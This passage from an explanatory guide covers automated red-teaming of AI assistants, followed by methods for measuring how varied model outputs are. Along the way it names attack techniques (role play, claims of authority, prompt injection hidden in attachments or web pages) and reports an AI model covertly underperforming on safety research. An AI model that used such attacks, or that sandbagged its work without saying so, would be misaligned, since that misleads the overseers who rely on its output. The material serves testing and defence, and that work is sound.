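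The team can also compare the list with one from outside. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give a model a project description and a catalogue of more than 100 ways to reduce risk, then ask which would help each part of the project. They report that most of the raw suggestions are impractical or too complex, but some are worth considering. In an earlier study they cite, researchers used the catalogue to reduce false statements by an AI system and judged 15% of its strategies both highly promising and new to that problem. If a strategy guards against something the theatre's list doesn't mention, the team may have found a missing hazard.

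For a more direct test, the team can collect past incidents from the theatre's own records, leave them out of the notes it gives the model, and count how many appear on the generated list. The incidents that don't appear show what kinds of hazard the model misses.

Two independent lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. Suppose there are *N* hazards in total. The model lists *a* of them, the staff list *b*, and *m* appear on both lists. If the model is as likely to find the hazards on the staff's list as any others, then *m*/*b* should be close to *a*/*N*, so:

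*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*

If the model lists 20 hazards, the staff list 15 and the lists share 10, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about 5 are missing. The team has to merge duplicates before counting.

The same formula applied to the two agents in *Spec-Driven PBT* gives 126 × 113 ÷ 70, or about 203 bugs, which is 34 more than they found between them. This could be too high, because the agents tended to find different kinds of bug, so their findings overlapped less than chance would predict. For hazards, the estimate is more likely to be too low, because the model and the staff will both list a failed internet connection, which increases the overlap, and both may miss rare hazards.

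## Red-teaming an AI system with another model

Suppose the theatre adds an AI assistant that answers customers' emails, looks up bookings and issues refunds. The team could negate the booking system's assumptions one at a time because that system accepts only a few kinds of event. The assistant accepts any text, so nobody can list every message a customer might send. The team can instead have a second model, called the attacker, search for messages that make the assistant, called the target, misbehave.

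### The loop

Automated red-teaming repeats five steps:

1. The team chooses a behaviour to test, such as refunding a ticket that the customer has already used.
2. The attacker writes messages meant to cause it.
3. A program sends each message to a copy of the target with invented bookings, and records the reply and any action.
4. A judge decides whether the behaviour occurred. For refunds, a program can compare the payments with the list of used tickets. For a rude or misleading reply, the judge is usually another model.
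5. The program saves the messages that succeeded, and the attacker uses the results to write more.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, ran an early version of this loop at DeepMind. They used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot built on Gopher itself. They gave the attacker the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it generated half a million different questions. A smaller model classified 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive, so the researchers found these failures without writing any questions by hand.

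They then used these successes to improve the attacker. Giving it successful questions as examples made it more effective, and its new questions were about as varied as before. Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept rewording one hypothetical question that worked.

### Why an attacker repeats itself

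Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose the theatre's attacker has two tricks, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 80%. If it uses the first with probability *q*, its average reward is 0.9*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), or 0.8 + 0.1*q*. This is highest when *q* is 1, so training pushes the attacker to drop the second trick, although the team needs to know about both.

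An attacker model can come to favor one of two equally good tricks. Early luck makes that trick more common, and it then earns more of the rewards. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) add in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that an attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to try anything new.

Developers often penalise the attacker for moving far from its original behaviour. A strong penalty preserves variety but can leave the attacker almost as ineffective as before training. Making the attacker's output more random helped only a little in experiments by Hong and colleagues, because a few dissimilar attacks can look diverse and still miss most of the attacks that work.

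### A bonus for novelty

One remedy is to subtract something from the reward when an attack resembles earlier ones. In simplified form:

reward = success score − λ × similarity to earlier attacks

Suppose λ is 0.5. A familiar attack with a success score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 earns a reward of 0.5, while a new one with a success score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 earns 0.6. If the attacker keeps repeating the new attack, its similarity to the record rises and its reward falls, so a different attack can then earn more.

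Hong and colleagues measured similarity by shared sequences of words and by embeddings. On models that follow instructions, their attacker found more successful attacks than one trained only for success, and the attacks were more varied. The gain in variety may not last, since *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past attacks encourage variety less as training continues.

### A grid to fill

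Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, specify in advance which kinds of attack they want. Their grid has ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, and the search tries to fill all 100 cells. A small version for the theatre might look like this after an hour:

| Behaviour | Role play | Claimed authority | Misspelled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds a used ticket | Success | Success | None yet |
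| Reveals another customer's booking | None yet | Success | None yet |
| Invents a discount | Success | None yet | None yet |

A thousand messages that claim authority to get a refund would fill only one of these nine cells.

To fill another cell, the program picks a saved message, such as the role play that got a refund, and an empty or weak cell, such as the one for misspelled messages that reveal a booking. A model rewrites the message once for the new behaviour and once for the new style. If the wording has hardly changed, the program discards the result. Otherwise it sends the new message to the target, and a judge compares the reply with the reply to the cell's current message. The program keeps the message that produced the more harmful reply in the cell.

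After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 saved attacks worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are old now. The search did worse when it ignored saved attacks or rewrote each attack only within its own cell, so an attack that works in one cell seems to be a useful starting point for attacks in other cells.

The original method keeps one attack per cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every attack that passes its quality threshold, which gives the team more examples of each weakness. In both methods, people choose the categories. If the theatre's grid has no column for messages in other languages, the team could fill every cell without noticing that nobody had tried such a message.

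### A reward for differing from past attempts

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separate what an attack should achieve from how it is worded. A model first writes many different goals, each with a yes/no question for the judge. The attacker then makes several attempts at one goal and can see its earlier ones. From the second attempt on, its reward is roughly:

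reward = success × (1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

The reward is the success score multiplied by one minus the similarity, so a high success score can't make up for a repeated attack. An attempt with a success score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.09, while one with a success score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.5 earns 0.30.

Attacks on different subjects can still use the same template. The researchers therefore removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal and compared the rest, which they call style. They also had to penalise long attacks, because the attacker could make its attempts look different by adding irrelevant text.

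They tested the method by trying to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe replies. Higher diversity scores in the table mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus from Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
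| Rewarded for differing from past attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, comparing style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last method's success rate was 17 points lower than that of training for success only, but its style diversity was almost ten times as high. These figures are averages of three runs that often differed widely, and success rates varied most with the novelty bonus.

The scores also leave out two problems. The attacks produced with the novelty bonus looked much alike to a human reader. The attackers in the last two rows usually provoked something unsafe, but they succeeded only 3% of the time at the specific goal they were given. They had mostly learned to trigger the general safety filter that supplied half of their success score.

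### Newer attackers

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026. It specialises in prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The theatre's assistant would face this risk whenever it opened a customer's attachment.

GPT-Red can test draft attacks on the target before it submits a final one. It earns a reward if the attack works and stays within the rules, for example by changing only the web page that a real attacker could control. The targets train at the same time, and their reward depends on resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Once they learn to resist one strategy, GPT-Red has to find another.

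Even with this arrangement, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies in early runs with a single target. Using many targets with different strengths helped. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine models, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others. They judged how varied the final GPT-Red's attacks were by reading them, so there is no figure to compare with other systems.

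GPT-Red found more working attacks on scenarios from a 2025 competition than the human competitors had. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts, so being able to test drafts probably explains part of GPT-Red's advantage. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

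OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time in the competition scenarios. On difficult attacks and whole types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, the attack success rate ranged from 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test. A low success rate on one set of scenarios may therefore not carry over to another.

An attacker model can also get better at pursuing goals it never saw in training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the small model Qwen3-8B with prompts that each contained a goal, a specific example of it and a suggested disguise. For their best version, chosen for its performance on the training goals, the attack success rate rose from 34% to 85% on those goals and from 21% to 29% on new ones.

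On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained versions. Among the trained versions, though, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks. Adding a reward for diversity improved both variety and success on new goals in one setup. In the setup that had worked best without this reward, adding it made training collapse, and the attacker almost stopped succeeding.

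### Watching diversity shrink

In November 2026, Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed this loss of variety during training. The attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the target was Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini, and both trained in turn. The attacker's reward depended only on success. After each of its 24 updates, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours, and Tava calculated:

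diversity retained = average distance between attacks now ÷ average distance before training

Diversity here is the average distance between the embeddings of attacks that aim at the same behaviour. In one run this distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so the attacker retained 60% of its original diversity. In a separate check at the end, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63%. Over the same period, the share of behaviours for which the first attack succeeded rose from 0–4% to 58–85%.

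In two runs, diversity rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value before falling, so a team that checked only after the first few updates would have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied. The strategies also changed, with attacks framed as fiction or a hypothetical case rising from 14% of the successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

Part of the measured loss of diversity may come from length, because the attacks grew longer during training and the embeddings of long attacks tend to be closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the three runs retained 68 to 72% of their diversity. Most of the final attacks were not near-copies of one another by Tava's measure. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show which part of the training caused the loss. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which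 could make the final figures look more certain than they are.

Repeated attacks matter most when developers use them to train the target. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study in which the training attacks clustered around two templates. After the target trained on them, an unfamiliar kind of attack succeeded against it 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

### Reporting techniques as well as successes

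Damianakis and Psounis argue that a red-teaming report should include technique coverage, the share of known techniques that succeeded at least once. They use a published list of 34 ways to construct a prompt injection. Their attacker, AUTOPI, can work through the whole list or concentrate on improving one attack that already works fairly well. They compared it with other attackers against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, using 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

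| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| AUTOPI, improving one attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |

The success rates come from runs with at most equal computing power, while the coverage figures allow the two rivals extra attempts. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, broke almost twice as many scenarios as AUTOPI did with the full list, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. If the theatre chose an attacker by success rate alone, it would pick Climbing the Hill and learn little about the techniques that attacker rarely uses.

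Leaving out a technique can make a target look safer than it is. Suppose the theatre's assistant resists 95% of role plays, 90% of claims of authority and 40% of attacks in other languages. Testing only the first two would give a worst result of 90%, when the true worst is 40%. Adding techniques can lower the worst result but never raise it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a real case in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

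AUTOPI writes its attacks from the same list that measures its coverage, which may favour it. To address this, the researchers labelled every attacker's successes from the text alone, ignoring the intended technique, and compared equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AUTOPI covered about 23 techniques, PIMiner 20 and Climbing the Hill 17. AUTOPI still led, but by much less than in the table. On a measure that uses only embeddings, PIMiner matched or beat AUTOPI across the full set of scenarios, although AUTOPI led on those that a standard attack could not break.

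Another weakness of coverage is that a technique with one success counts as much as one with a hundred. The theatre's team needs both figures and a list of the techniques that the attacker tried without success. A technique that failed 200 times and one that nobody tried both add nothing to coverage, but only the untried one is a gap in the test.

### Long simulated conversations

Some failures develop over many messages. A customer might chat pleasantly, mention a bereavement and only then ask the assistant to break the refund rules. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing such cases. A model called the auditor plays the user and simulates any tools that the model being tested tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception or flattery. For the theatre, the auditor could play both the customer and the booking database,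 so no real booking would be at risk.

In the first demonstration of Petri, all 14 leading models tested had problems (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior*, 2025). By May 2026, Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Petri 3.0 was released at the same time.

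Implausible details, such as unlikely bookings returned by the database, can reveal to the target that a conversation is simulated. The target may then behave better than it would with a real customer. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures to address this by making the conversations more realistic, and also added 70 new scenarios.

### What a run can support

A confirmed failure is a fact about the version of the target that was tested. To confirm one, someone has to read the exchange, check that a real user could have sent the input, and run it again, because the target's replies may vary. A flag from the judge isn't enough, because most flagged replies can be harmless even when the judge is fairly accurate. Suppose 20 of 10,000 replies are real failures, and the judge catches 18 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless replies. It will flag about 118 replies, and only about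 15% of them will be real failures.

Judges make mistakes even on clear questions. When Samvelyan and colleagues compared verdicts on 100 exchanges, two people agreed with each other 83% of the time, and people agreed with the two judge models 81% and 78% of the time. An attacker that trains against a judge can also learn to exploit its mistakes. In an early experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues, the judge was a program that counted any reply containing code as malware, so the attacker learned to ask for a vaguely described script.

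A success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Tava's attackers at their last checkpoint succeeded on the first attempt for 58 to 81% of behaviours, and within eight attempts for all of them.

A run that finds no failures only puts a probable upper limit on the failure rate for the kind of attack tried. Suppose the judge finds no failures in 1,000 independent attacks. If the target failed on 0.3% of such attacks, the chance of this result would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 0.3%. If the judge misses half of all failures, that limit doubles to 0.6%.

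Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones the attacker wrote. Perez and colleagues likewise treat finding no failures as evidence of low risk only on the kind of inputs they tested. If the 1,000 attacks are rewordings of one trick, they are not independent, and they provide almost no evidence about other tricks.

The attacker may also have searched less thoroughly than it could. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The theatre's team can check for this by planting a weakness in a copy of the assistant, much as it planted flaws to test a reviewer. For example, the team could delete the rule against refunding used tickets from the copy's instructions and run the same search. If the attacker doesn't find that weakness either, its failure to break the real assistant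 is poor evidence that the assistant is safe.

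## Measuring whether alternatives differ

AUTOPI's attacks covered the most techniques, but another attacker's matched or beat them on an embedding-based measure of variety. Similarly, when a team asks a model for alternative designs, how varied the designs appear depends on how the team measures variety.

Suppose the theatre's team opens ten fresh sessions and requests one design for the booking system in each. Six of the designs hold a seat while the customer pays. Three send every request for a performance through a single queue. In the tenth, customers choose a price band, and the server assigns seats and charges cards after sales close, so nobody competes for a particular seat.

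### Differ in what?

The same ten designs can be ten different designs or almost a single one:

| What the team compares | How the ten designs divide |
|---|---|
| Wording | 10 groups of 1 |
| Components (the existing database, an extra memory store or a rented service) | 4, 4 and 2 |
| Mechanism (hold, queue or later assignment) | 6, 3 and 1 |
| Failure when the payment company is offline for a day | 9 and 1 |

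In the last row, nine designs stop selling, while the tenth can keep taking requests because it charges cards later.

All of these counts are correct, and which one to use depends on why the team wants alternatives. If it worries that holds are a bad idea in general, it needs designs with different mechanisms. If it wants something to fall back on during an outage, it needs designs that fail in different situations, and a list of holds and queues offers no protection. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity has meaning only in a context, and asks the people concerned to name the differences that matter to them. The team should do this before it reads the designs, so that it can't choose whichever row makes the list look best.

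The choice between measuring meaning and measuring style can also change a comparison between people and models. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares essays that people and language models wrote on the same topics, using a score for how many distinct essays each set is equivalent to. For meaning, the human essays scored 89.0 and the models' essays 83.8, a small difference. For style, the human essays scored 3.3, more than twice the models' 1.57.

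### Counting groups

The simplest measure is the number of groups of equivalent answers. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A program compares each new answer with one answer from each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The number of groups among *k* answers is called distinct*ₖ*, and for the theatre's ten designs it is 3.

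This count ignores how evenly the designs are spread. Groups of 6, 3 and 1 score 3, and so do groups of 4, 3 and 3. Entropy takes the sizes into account by measuring how hard it is to predict which group a randomly chosen design belongs to. If *pᵢ* is the share of designs in group *i*, then:

entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

For the theatre, this is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

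An entropy of 0.90 is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it into an effective number of alternatives by raising *e* to that power. Ten groups of equal size have an entropy of ln 10, which converts back to 10. The theatre's designs give *e*^0.90, or about 2.5, so they are about as diverse as two and a half equally common designs. The other rows of the table give 10 for wording, 2.9 for components and 1.4 for failures.

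In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) apply this measure to the claims that language models make about a topic. They prefer it to plain entropy because its ratios are meaningful. A set with an effective number of 5 is twice as diverse as one with 2.5, although its entropy is only 1.8 times as high.

The number of groups matters more to a team that will build one design, because the team needs only one good example of each mechanism. The effective number is better for comparing prompts or models, because it shows how strongly each one favours its usual answer.

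Both counts are sensitive to grouping mistakes when the list is short. If someone wrongly puts one of the six hold designs in a group of its own, the sizes become 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the effective number rises from 2.5 to 3.2. The program in *NoveltyBench* agreed with people on 79% of test pairs, so a person should check the groups in a list of ten.

### Measuring distances

Grouping forces a yes or no on every pair, but a queue with short holds is partly like a hold design. Measures based on distance allow for degrees. Researchers usually calculate an embedding for each text and define the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, give formulas for two common summaries. With *n* designs and a distance *dᵢⱼ* between designs *i* and *j*:

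mean pairwise distance = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *dᵢⱼ*, over all pairs

mean nearest-neighbour distance = (1/*n*) × Σ (the smallest *dᵢⱼ* for each design *i*)

Suppose the distance between two designs is 0 if they are in the same group and 1 if they are not. The theatre's ten designs, in groups of six, three and one, form 45 pairs. Of these, 6 × 3 + 6 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 27 contain designs from different groups, so the mean pairwise distance is 27/45, or 0.6. Nine designs share a group with another design, so their nearest neighbour is at distance 0. The tenth is alone in its group, so its nearest neighbour is at distance 1, and the mean nearest-neighbour distance is 0.1.

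| Ten designs | Mean pairwise distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two groups of 5 | 0.56 | 0 | 2 |
| Groups of 6, 3 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Five groups of 2 | 0.89 | 0 | 5 |
| All different | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The mean pairwise distance rises quickly with the number of different designs, then levels off, and going from five to ten adds only 0.11. The nearest-neighbour distance detects duplicates well, but it is the same for five pairs of identical designs as for ten copies of one design.

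Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, combine the two ideas by calculating an effective number directly from similarities. The steps are:

1. Put the similarity of every pair of designs in an *n* × *n* table, *K*, with 1 for a design compared with itself.
2. Divide every entry by *n*.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the result, written λ₁ to λ*ₙ*. These numbers add up to 1 and play the part of the group shares.
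4. Calculate exp(−Σ λ*ᵢ* ln λ*ᵢ*), counting any zero eigenvalue as contributing nothing.

If similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the theatre's table contains a 6 × 6 block of ones, a 3 × 3 block of ones, a single one, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the largest block by a column of six ones gives a column of six sixes, so 6 is an eigenvalue. The block's other eigenvalues are zero because its rows are identical. The other two blocks give 3 and 1 in the same way. Dividing by ten gives 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and seven zeros. The nonzero values are the shares used for the entropy, so the Vendi score is also about 2.5.

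The advantage appears when groups are partly similar. If the team sets the similarity between holds and queues to 0.5, because both sell particular seats one at a time, the eigenvalues change to about 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10, and the score falls to 2.2.

In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) applied a version of the Vendi score to 73 websites that graduate students had built with the same AI tool, Lovable. Each site was for a different business, and the marking scheme rewarded original design. The score was equivalent to roughly a dozen distinct designs. One clustering put 88% of the sites in six clusters, and other reasonable settings produced between three and twelve clusters. Boussioux and colleagues warn against reading any of these figures as a literal number of designs, because nobody had yet checked the similarity measurements against people's judgements. They also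 had no comparable sites built without the tool, so a dozen could be normal for a class of students.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in how many topics they covered, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how far apart the topics were. A good measure should rank the sets correctly by diversity. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others, and Su and colleagues advise against it. Graph entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best overall. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score.

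No measure responded to only one kind of difference, and some results changed with the embedding model. Results from 10,000 sentences may also not apply to ten designs. For a short list, the choice of measure probably matters less than whether the similarities between items are accurate.

### Why embeddings mislead

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two pairs of ideas for fitness products whose embedding similarity doesn't match how alike the ideas are. One person suggested "eating more fruits and vegetables daily to strengthen the body", and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day and named four kinds. These ideas are nearly the same, but their similarity is only 0.37. A model suggested a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which are different products, but it described both in the same way, with sensors,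 tracking and a companion app, and their similarity is 0.71.

Errors of this size can reverse a comparison. If ten people reworded a single idea and every pair of versions had a similarity of 0.37, the Vendi score would be about 6.9. Ten different products with pairwise similarities of 0.71 would score about 3.2.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found the same fault in mathematics, where it is easier to say what counts as a different approach. People judged whether the two correct solutions in each of 80 pairs used the same approach, and the researchers compared these judgments with two distance measures, one based on shared word pairs and one on embeddings. Both measures missed some real differences, because solutions to the same problem share a lot of material, such as the restated conditions, whatever their approach. Both also registered differences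 where the approach was the same. For example, rewriting *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0 increases the measured distance between two solutions without changing the method.

The measures could usually tell a set with one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. That is a serious weakness for the theatre's team, which will want to know whether the tenth design adds a new mechanism.

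The wrong measure can also hide a loss of variety. Lee and colleagues examined three training methods that reward a model for varied wording, equations or embeddings. Before training, 16 correct solutions from one model contained an average of 1.96 different approaches. Ordinary training reduced this to 1.76, and the three methods reduced it further, to between 1.51 and 1.57. On a smaller model, two of the three did slightly better than ordinary training.

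A language model can do the grouping instead. GPT-5.2 sorted solutions by approach and agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. On the 64 pairs where both people agreed, the model disagreed with them on 2.

### Coding each idea

Deng and colleagues used a coding scheme instead of embeddings. They described each fitness product by its industry context (such as strength or recovery), the psychological need it meets (such as fun or convenience) and its form (such as an app or a wearable). A portable set of dumbbells for holidays is coded as "strength, convenience, traditional equipment". The 9 contexts, 9 needs and 10 forms allow 810 combinations.

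They then measure a set of ideas by the number of categories it covers, the number of combinations, and the average number of dimensions on which two ideas differ. The theatre's team could code its designs by mechanism, components and behaviour in an outage. Two hold designs that share a mechanism and both stop selling in an outage, but use different databases, would differ on one of the three dimensions.

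Claude drafted the categories from the ideas, and the researchers revised them. They merged "guidance" with "progress tracking" because many products fitted both. They also dropped a fourth dimension, the product's core function, because it repeated the psychological need. Without these changes, one difference would count twice. For the theatre, "uses a queue" and "handles requests in order" should not be separate dimensions.

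GPT-4o then assigned the final labels. When Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the labeling, the two models chose the same label 77% of the time. The totals differed less than the individual labels did. In a comparison of 99 people with 99 GPT-4o sessions, each contributing ten ideas, the people covered 208 combinations by one model's labels and 224 by the other's, while the sessions covered 89 and 90.

So the people's ideas were still much more varied even when differences in wording were ignored. To compare this gap across measures, Deng and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of ten people and ten sessions, then divided the average difference in scores by the typical spread between draws.

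| Measure | Standardised gap between people and the model |
|---|---|
| Categories covered | 6.8 |
| Combinations covered | 5.0 |
| Dimensions on which two ideas differ | 6.6 |
| Embeddings: share of unique concepts | 4.6 |
| Embeddings: distance from the average of the other ideas | 16.4 |

Deng and colleagues had suspected that embeddings exaggerate the gap in diversity between models and people. One embedding measure did, by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3, but the other gave a smaller gap than any category measure. They conclude that the comparison does not establish a single true gap. A claim that a model is "three times less diverse" than people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured diversity.

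### When to stop asking

More requests will usually produce more groups, but each new one takes longer to find. Rarefaction describes this slowdown by calculating how many groups a smaller random sample of the same designs would contain. If there are *n* designs, with *nᵢ* of them in group *i*, the expected number of groups in a sample of *m* is:

Σ (1 − C(*n* − *nᵢ*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*))

Here C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*, and each term is the chance that the sample includes at least one design from group *i*. A sample of five of the theatre's ten designs is certain to include a hold design, because only four designs are of other kinds. It includes a queue design with probability 0.92 and the price-band design with probability 0.5, so the expected number of kinds in the sample is 2.4.

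| Designs sampled | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected groups | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The curve is still rising at the end, where the tenth design adds 0.1 of a group on average. That figure always equals the number of groups with a single member divided by the number of designs, which is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next design will start a new group. According to *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), the estimate varies a lot in small samples. With ten designs, one grouping mistake could raise it from 10% to 20%.

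A firmer rule is to stop only after a long run of samples with nothing new. Such a run puts an upper limit on the chance that the next sample belongs to a new group, just as a run of failed attacks does for a system's failure rate. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) puts this limit at 3/*n* after *n* such samples, with 95% confidence. The theatre's team would need 30 designs in a row without a new mechanism to bring the limit down to 10%, and 150 to bring it down to 2%. The rule assumes that the team chose *n* in advance, so the confidence level is only approximate if they check after every design.

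Both calculations assume independent samples from an unchanging source. Ten designs from one session are not independent, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Changing the prompt or the model changes the source, so the count has to start again. A flat curve means that the current prompt will produce few new mechanisms, but a different prompt might still produce one that nobody has seen. Some curves don't flatten at all. According to *Knowing when to stop* (2025), Cantus, a catalogue of chants, kept gaining new chants at a roughly constant rate as it grew.

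Rarefaction also makes lists of different lengths comparable. Suppose a second prompt produces 30 designs that use five mechanisms, in groups of 18, 8, 2, 1 and 1. The first prompt produced only three mechanisms, but a random ten of the second prompt's designs would contain 3.2 on average, so most of the difference comes from generating more designs. Ibrahim and colleagues instead count how many outputs a method needs to match the diversity of 150 ordinary ones.

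Equal sample sizes can still favour the less varied source. Ten designs may reveal everything that a repetitive prompt can produce, while a more inventive prompt has many rare designs left to show. Wright and colleagues therefore cut each sample down to the same estimated coverage, which is the share of the source's future output that belongs to groups already seen. If *f*₁ groups have one member and *f*₂ have two, then:

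coverage = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)

The first prompt has one group with a single member and none with two, so its coverage is 1 − 0.1 × 1, or 90%.

### Counting only what works

Nonsensical answers can raise the score on all of these measures. If an eleventh session produced the answer "paint the seats blue", that answer would form its own group and raise the effective number of alternatives from 2.5 to 3.1. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

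The models in *NoveltyBench* show how far apart the two can be. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, gave 6.7 distinct answers out of ten, the most of the 20 models tested. Gemma 2 2B gave 5.7. But on a score that also counts quality, Gemma got 4.6 out of 10 and Llama only 2.8. The score imagines a user who reads the answers in order and asks for another with probability *p*, set at 0.8:

utility = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pᵏ*) × Σ *pⁱ*⁻¹*uᵢ*

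The quality of answer *i*, written *uᵢ*, is scored from 1 to 10, or zero if the answer repeats an earlier one. Suppose each of the theatre's designs scores 8. If the three mechanisms come first, second and third on the list, the utility is about 4.4. If they come first, fifth and tenth, it is 2.8, because the user may stop reading before reaching the later ones.

In a total like this, high quality can still make up for repetition, and variety can make up for low quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a stricter rule for training models, under which an answer earns credit for being different only if its quality passes a threshold. Without the threshold, a model can earn that credit with irrelevant or malformed text, or by switching to another language.

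For a booking system, the threshold can be passing a test. Suppose the team simulates all ten designs and finds that the price-band design sells more tickets than the band has seats. The nine designs that work fall into groups of 6 and 3, which count as 1.9 alternatives, compared with 2.5 for all ten. The team should report both figures, because the failed design is the only one that uses a third mechanism and may be worth repairing.

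People should not rate a list's variety while judging whether its designs work. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people rating diversity often confuse it with quality. It is safer to ask whether each design meets the requirements, ask separately which designs share a mechanism, and calculate the variety from the answers.

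## Why alternatives resemble each other, and how to widen the set

Six of the theatre's ten designs hold a seat while the customer pays, although each design came from a fresh session. Models repeat themselves on much simpler requests too. For *Forty Shades of Blue*, researchers asked the small model Qwen3-8B 100 times to name a shade of blue and got 18 different answers. The repetition has several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

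### One pool of knowledge

Each person knows only a small part of what people collectively know. Deng and colleagues imagine a birdwatcher who invents a hiking app that plans routes around migrating birds, and a software engineer who dislikes exercise and turns workouts into a game. Pretraining combines text from millions of people into a single set of probabilities, and every session starts from that set.

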